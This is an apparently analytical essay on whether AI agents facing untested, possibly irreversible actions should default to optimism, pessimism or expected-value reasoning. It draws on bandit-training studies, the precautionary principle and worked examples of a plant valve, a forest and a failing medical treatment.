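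Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, report that language models trained to explore were more likely than untrained ones to stop exploring too early and miss the best option. They trained the models on bandit problems with five options. In one version, the model earned a reward of 1 when it made the same choice as an upper-confidence-bound algorithm and 0 otherwise. The trained models performed about as well as the algorithm, even in runs six times as long as those in training. But they often gave up on an option after a few poor results, while the algorithm would have tried it again.

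The two studies do not contradict each other, because they rewarded different behavior. Ye and colleagues rewarded discoveries directly, while Chen and colleagues' models could earn most of the available reward by copying the algorithm's ordinary choices, even if they neglected to return occasionally to a poor option as it did. Designers therefore cannot assume that a model will keep exploring just because its training encouraged exploration, or that it will stop exploring when the bonus ends.

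Neither study followed agents into real use. None of the studies in this section reports an accident traced to an exploration bonus, but they tested training methods and did not investigate accidents. To establish such a link, investigators would need to compare the agent with one trained the same way but without the bonus, since an agent may also run a destructive command by chance or because it misunderstood its instructions.

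## Which default suits high-stakes settings

An agent working on a live system will encounter actions that nobody has tried there, such as a cleanup command that might delete a customer's records. Its designers need a default rule for how it handles such actions until it has evidence about them. The rule can be optimistic or pessimistic, or it can have the agent weigh the possible outcomes by probability.

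### The argument for pessimism

The case for a pessimistic default rests on four premises:

1. Some untested actions are catastrophic.
2. The agent cannot tell which ones.
3. The loss is irreversible and exceeds anything the agent could gain by learning.
4. The agent has a known option that is tolerable.

If all four are true, the agent should leave an untested action alone until evidence clears it.

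Liaw and Plaut (2025) similarly argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes. Where that assumption is false, they write, an agent without enough evidence should prefer inaction. In their model, the agent meets a new situation in every round and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and it has similar results in similar situations.

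Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. In their proof, losses grow with unfamiliarity, and situations vary so much that their average unfamiliarity is infinite. Standard bandit algorithms such as UCB1 start this way, by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only in fairly familiar situations and stops acting where the results have been harmful. Its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, though the bound is useful only when a few numbers are enough to describe a situation.

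Philosophers have debated the same question under the name of the precautionary principle. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* places the principle in a tradition built on the maxim "Live to fight another day". One version of the principle is maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Maximin is implausible as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, even if there is a 99 percent chance that the second would yield 15.

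According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore accepts maximin only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably and the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. That minimum must also be acceptable, and the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes that are realistic. These conditions are close to the four premises.

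### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that setting C is disastrous and *D* the damage outside the plant. A good C is worth 90 and a wreck is worth −*D*, so the expected value of trying C is 90(1 − *p*) − *Dp*. This is more than the 60 for staying at A when

*p* < 30/(90 + *D*)

The last column of the table shows how many identical valves would have to run at C without a failure before engineers could be 95 percent confident that *p* is below the limit.

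| Outside damage | Trying C pays if *p* is below | Valves needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 2.75% | 108 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | about 100,000 |

For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, an optimistic controller tries C and a pessimistic one refuses it, even though the value of *p* should determine the choice.

Their mistakes differ in size, however. Refusing C never causes a loss of more than 30, while trying it can cause a loss of 60 + *D*. If the designers have no idea whether *p* is above or below the limit, the case for refusing is weak when there is no outside damage and gets stronger as *D* grows.

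### Catastrophes that are merely imaginable

People can imagine any action leading to catastrophe. If that were enough to make an action suspect, a pessimistic agent would have to reject every action. One proposed version of the precautionary principle does go this far if taken literally, because it rules out every option that has any chance, however small, of an outcome below a fixed level.

The usual reply is to require that a feared catastrophe be minimally plausible. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that precaution is not warranted against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful", and notes that another author calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". Setting C easily meets the requirement, because engineers can explain how it might wreck the plant by raising the pressure beyond what the seals can withstand. They have no such explanation for why A would suddenly destroy the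 plant.

However, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids failures that nobody has thought of only because it considers far-fetched worlds. The plausibility test would remove that protection by excluding every world without a plausible mechanism. This hardly matters for a valve with a few known ways to fail, but it matters more for an agent with broad access to other people's computers, because its designers cannot list what might go wrong.

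### Whether a capable agent would foresee the danger

The premise that the agent cannot tell which actions are catastrophic looks doubtful for an agent that knows a lot. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that people don't have to buy a tiger to learn that tigers are dangerous. A reader of Cohen's post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* similarly argued that people trying a new food or meeting someone new have a good idea of what to expect, because they know a lot about the world in general. The objection is stronger now, since developers train language models on a great deal of text about valves, seals and burst boilers.

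But knowing the risk in advance does not make optimism safe. Even if an optimistic controller had learned from a manual that C destroys 99 out of 100 valves of this type, it would still try C. General knowledge provides an estimate of *p*, which helps only if the agent's decision rule uses *p*.

The agent also needs the right kind of knowledge. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can have a model of its surroundings and still miss a danger. In its example, an agent can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing a patch of ice or in 20 by going around. Half the time, the ice breaks and the agent is stuck for the rest of a 50-step episode. Crossing therefore takes an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so the 20-step detour is better.

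A model trained in the usual way, to minimize squared error, predicts the average of all possible outcomes. Here the average lies somewhere between crossing and falling in, so the plan appears to involve no fall. The planner also scores plans by how close to the goal they end, which makes an agent that fell near the goal look successful.

Chowdhury and colleagues' own planner samples eight possible futures for each plan and averages how long they take. It had the highest average success rate on nine simulated tasks. But eight samples can easily miss a rare disaster. If the ice broke 1 percent of the time, all eight futures would show a safe crossing in 92 percent of cases. The planner also learned about irreversible outcomes from recorded episodes that included them, so the agent would have to infer the danger of an unrecorded action like C from something else.

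Finally, the estimate has to be accurate near the probability at which the decision changes. If the outside damage is 1,000,000, the controller must be able to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. Knowing from a textbook why seals fail isn't enough to work out the odds for this valve after 12 years of corrosion.

An agent must also recognize the limits of its knowledge. Amodei and colleagues warn that learning systems are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions. For example, an agent might overload a power grid because it is mistakenly sure that one region is short of power. An agent can therefore use foresight to deal with many familiar dangers, but the premise still holds for unfamiliar dangers and for familiar ones whose odds nobody knows precisely enough.

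### What waiting and small trials can teach

Economists' main concept for irreversible choices when more information may arrive is quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying the choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. If the owner waits, they learn how valuable the forest is. Clearing it then brings 140, and keeping it brings a total of 320 if it is very valuable or 60 if it is not. With an even chance of each, waiting is worth 230, while a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190.

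The same reasoning applies to the valve if news about C is on its way. Suppose engineers are already inspecting the seals and will know in 50 steps whether C is safe. Staying at A until then and choosing the better setting afterwards is worth

60 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) + 0.99⁵⁰ × (90(1 − *p*) + 60*p*) ≈ 78.2 − 18.2*p*

With no outside damage, trying C immediately is now worthwhile only if *p* is below about 16 percent, instead of 33. With a damage of 1,000, the limit falls from 2.75 to 1.1 percent. The controller becomes more cautious without being pessimistic, because it still maximizes expected value. But as the OECD points out, delay doesn't help if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

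Often the only way to learn about an action is to take it. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) describes two 1984 papers, by Miller and Lad and by Freeman, which conclude that in such cases it is best to develop at least a small part of a natural area right away. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano assume, more realistically, that larger trials are more likely to be informative. Felling a few trees, for instance, reveals little about whether a species will die out. In their model, the chance to learn from a trial often leads to partial development. When information may also arrive without a trial, that chance can even lead the decision-maker to preserve more than before.

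A small trial can risk little and still be informative, which seriously challenges the premise that the loss exceeds anything the agent could learn. The strength of this challenge depends on whether a smaller trial does less harm. Someone who fells ten trees loses only those trees, but a controller that opens the valve to C for one second may lose the whole plant. For the controller, the closest thing to a small trial is the low-pressure seal test, and several of the methods for keeping an optimistic agent within safety limits involve looking for such tests.

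The value of a trial also grows with the number of people who can use the result. Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical plants and tries C in one of them. If C is good, every plant gains 30, for a total of 30,000. With an outside damage of 1,000, the expected gain exceeds the expected damage for *p* up to about 97 percent. With a damage of 1,000,000, the limit is 2.9 percent, about a thousand times the limit for a single plant. Designers who rely on this premise therefore have to count the gains to everyone. The neighbors of the test plant may fairly object that they would bear the damage while most of the gains went elsewhere, which an expected total leaves out.

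### When caution is the dangerous choice

A pessimistic default needs a known option to fall back on, and doing nothing is not always safe. Amodei and colleagues mention someone carrying a heavy box, for whom suddenly stopping is not passive at all. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining always earns a reward of 0, but a surgical robot that stops in the middle of an operation may kill the patient.

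Pessimism can be a poor default when the known option is also fatal. Suppose a patient's usual treatment is failing and offers an expected 6 months of life, while an untested one would give 60 months if it works and 1 month if it does not. A pessimist compares 1 month with 6 and refuses the new treatment, even if it has a 90 percent chance of working. But the patient would be risking 5 months for a possible gain of 54, so the new treatment gives a longer life on average if its chance of working is above 8.5 percent. An optimist would choose it at any chance above zero, which is also a mistake.

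Chen (2026) studies this kind of situation mathematically in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*. An agent has a stock of something, such as money, and faces permanent ruin if it runs out. In one example, the safe action loses 16 at every step. A gamble gains 30 with a probability of 40 percent and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The safe action is better while the stock is large. Once the stock is down to 16 or less, the safe action makes ruin certain at the next step, while the gamble has a 40 percent chance of avoiding it. Gambling near ruin was the best policy in all 69 declining situations that Chen tested.

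The result reverses when the stock is growing. In another example, the safe action gains 1 per step, and the gamble gains 5.1 on average but sometimes loses 30. The best policy is to play safe while a single loss could mean ruin and to gamble only with a larger stock. The valve plant at A resembles this second case, but it resembles the first if pressure is building and only a relief setting that nobody has used could save it.

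In Chen's example, though, the agent knows the odds of its gamble, and ruin is equally bad however it happens. If the relief setting might release poison over a town, using it could be worse than losing the plant. The example justifies gambling when the agent can estimate the odds and the worst outcome is no worse than what will happen anyway, but it does not justify optimism about the unknown.

Sometimes it is unclear which choice is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sven Ove Hansson's case of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water. The harm to the animals counts as −5 and the death of the lake as −12.

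| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, since its worst outcome is −12 and the treatment's is −17. Under a rule that minimizes the largest regret, the treatment is better, because it falls short of the best choice by at most 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Supporters have defended each rule as the right form of precaution. By expected value, the treatment is better if its chance of saving the lake is above 42 percent.

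A pessimistic controller has to examine its known option as strictly as the untested ones, and keep doing so as conditions change. If the known option could also end in a wreck, the worst cases are equally bad, and the controller has to compare their probabilities.

### Expected value when the probability is a guess

Maximizing expected value handles all of these cases with one rule. An agent that follows it tries C when the risk is small enough, waits for the inspection when waiting is worth more, and gives the failing patient the new treatment. Engineers with records of 100,000 similar valves don't need a default, because they can calculate the expected value from those records.

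But *p* is often a guess, and a guess about a rare event can easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Suppose the outside damage is 1,000,000, and the designers are 90 percent sure that *p* is 0.001 percent but think there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent. The average is about 0.1 percent, more than 30 times the limit, so the controller should refuse C even though the designers think it is probably safe enough. If they had entered only their best guess, the controller would have opened the valve. When the possible damage is very large, an expected-value calculation that includes doubt about *p* will often lead to the same choice as pessimism.

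Maximization bias affects estimates of danger as well as estimates of value. The more options an agent compares, the more its designers should distrust a low estimate of *p* for the one it picks.

When estimates are uncertain, regulators use precautionary defaults, which are assumptions with a built-in safety margin that apply until better information arrives. For example, toxicologists usually set a limit for people by dividing the dose that was acceptable in animal experiments by 100. They use this factor as a safety margin, not as an estimate of how much more sensitive people are.

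Designers could similarly multiply their estimate of *p* by 100 before comparing it with the limit. With a damage of 1,000,000, an estimate of 1 in 10 million would become 1 in 100,000, and the controller could try C. An estimate of 1 in a million would become 1 in 10,000, and the controller would stay at A. The factor of 100 is a judgment, and it would be too cautious in some cases and too lax in others. But unlike under pure pessimism, evidence about *p* could still change the controller's choice.

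For a plant that runs acceptably at A, this kind of default is much safer than optimism. Whoever wants to use C must show, to an agreed standard short of certainty, that it is safe. If an action instead counts as safe until someone proves it harmful, its supporters may have a reason not to investigate it. The margin should not apply automatically when the known option is failing. If the controller multiplies the relief setting's estimated risk by 100 but leaves the estimated risk of staying at A unchanged, it could stay at A until the plant is lost.
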